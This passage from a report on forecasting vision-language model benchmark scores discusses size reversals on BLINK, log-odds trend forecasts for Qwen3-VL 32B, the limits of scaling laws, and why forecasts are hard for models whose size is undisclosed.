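| Any two sizes, the nine BLINK subtasks without recurring reversals | 23 of 423 | 5.4% |
| Any two sizes, the five BLINK subtasks with recurring reversals | 72 of 235 | 30.6% |
| Any two sizes, Multi-view Reasoning | 22 of 47 | 46.8% |

The last two rates are too pessimistic for a new family. Those subtasks are on the list because larger models did badly on them, and some of those failures were due to chance. But a buyer who needs a model to judge camera motion has little reason to assume that the larger one is better.

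Predicting a model's actual score is harder than predicting how the models will rank. One simple way to forecast the score of Qwen3-VL 32B from only the 2B, 4B and 8B scores is to convert each score to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and fit a straight line against the logarithm of the parameter count. The table compares this forecast with the assumption that the 32B will score the same as the 8B.

| Test | 2B, 4B, 8B | Forecast from the trend | Forecast from the 8B alone | Actual 32B |
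|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, test | 41.6, 48.7, 51.0 | 61.1 | 51.0 | 57.0 |
| BLINK, whole | 54.7, 66.4, 65.9 | 77.1 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| BLINK, Jigsaw | 64.7, 84.0, 71.3 | 82.0 | 71.3 | 62.0 |

The trend across the three smaller models predicts the 32B's MMMU score better than the 8B's score does, with an error of 4 points. On BLINK as a whole, the trend is off by 10 points and the 8B's score by less than one. Both forecasts are too high on Jigsaw, where the trend is off by 20 points, about five times the standard error of a score on 150 questions. Those three models' scores were enough to predict that scores would keep rising on MMMU, but not how far the 32B would fall on Jigsaw.

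More careful methods have the same weakness at the edge of the data. The Separable Law was least accurate for the smallest and largest models in a series, and a forecast for a model larger than any yet released is always for the largest size. The law's typical error at these extremes is 7.4 points, more than the gain from most doublings of the backbone. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) reports better results with a law based on capability. It left out one of four language-model families at a time, fitted the law to the others and predicted the missing family's scores. The predictions mostly followed the measured curves and put the sizes in the right order, though they were well off for a few checkpoints.

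A forecast can also fail because the effect of a training method can depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes algorithmic improvements that do little or even harm in small training runs but help more as computation grows. In an invented example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. Results from small siblings trained with such a method would understate its benefit for a large model. Jigsaw shows that small siblings can also overstate a method's benefit.

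Forecasting scores on one benchmark from scores on another is no safer. Peinl and Tischler compared MMMU scores with scores on their German school test. The two scores rose together roughly linearly for Qwen2.5-VL, but InternVL3 did much worse on the school test than its MMMU scores suggested. Ovis2 followed the trend at 4B and 16B but fell below it at 34B. A forecast based on Qwen2.5-VL would have been too optimistic for InternVL3, and one based on the smaller Ovis2 models would have been too optimistic for the 34B model.

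### Models of undisclosed size

Outsiders can't test how size affects performance in many leading models, because the developers keep parameter counts secret. Saxena and colleagues left such models out for this reason. Names like GPT-5.4 nano, mini and full indicate the order of size, but not whether one model is twice or fifty times as large as the next, or whether the models share a vision encoder.

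You can't reliably infer a model's size from its score either. GPT-5.4 scored 51.6% on DistortBench, within about a point of both Kimi-VL A3B and InternVL3.5 38B, although InternVL3.5 38B has more than twelve times as many active parameters as Kimi-VL A3B. The size you would infer also depends on the part of the test. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 4B both scored 72.9% on the strongest damage, but on the mildest, GPT-5.4 scored 38.4% and Qwen3.5 4B scored 55.4%.

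Estimates of training computation are not reliable. According to Kaplan, public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Anyone who used them to place those models on a scaling curve would have attributed some of the gains from better algorithms to computation.

Forecasts based on release dates don't require model sizes, but they combine the effects of larger models, better algorithms and longer post-training. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Without knowing the model's size, outsiders can't tell how much of that jump came from scale.
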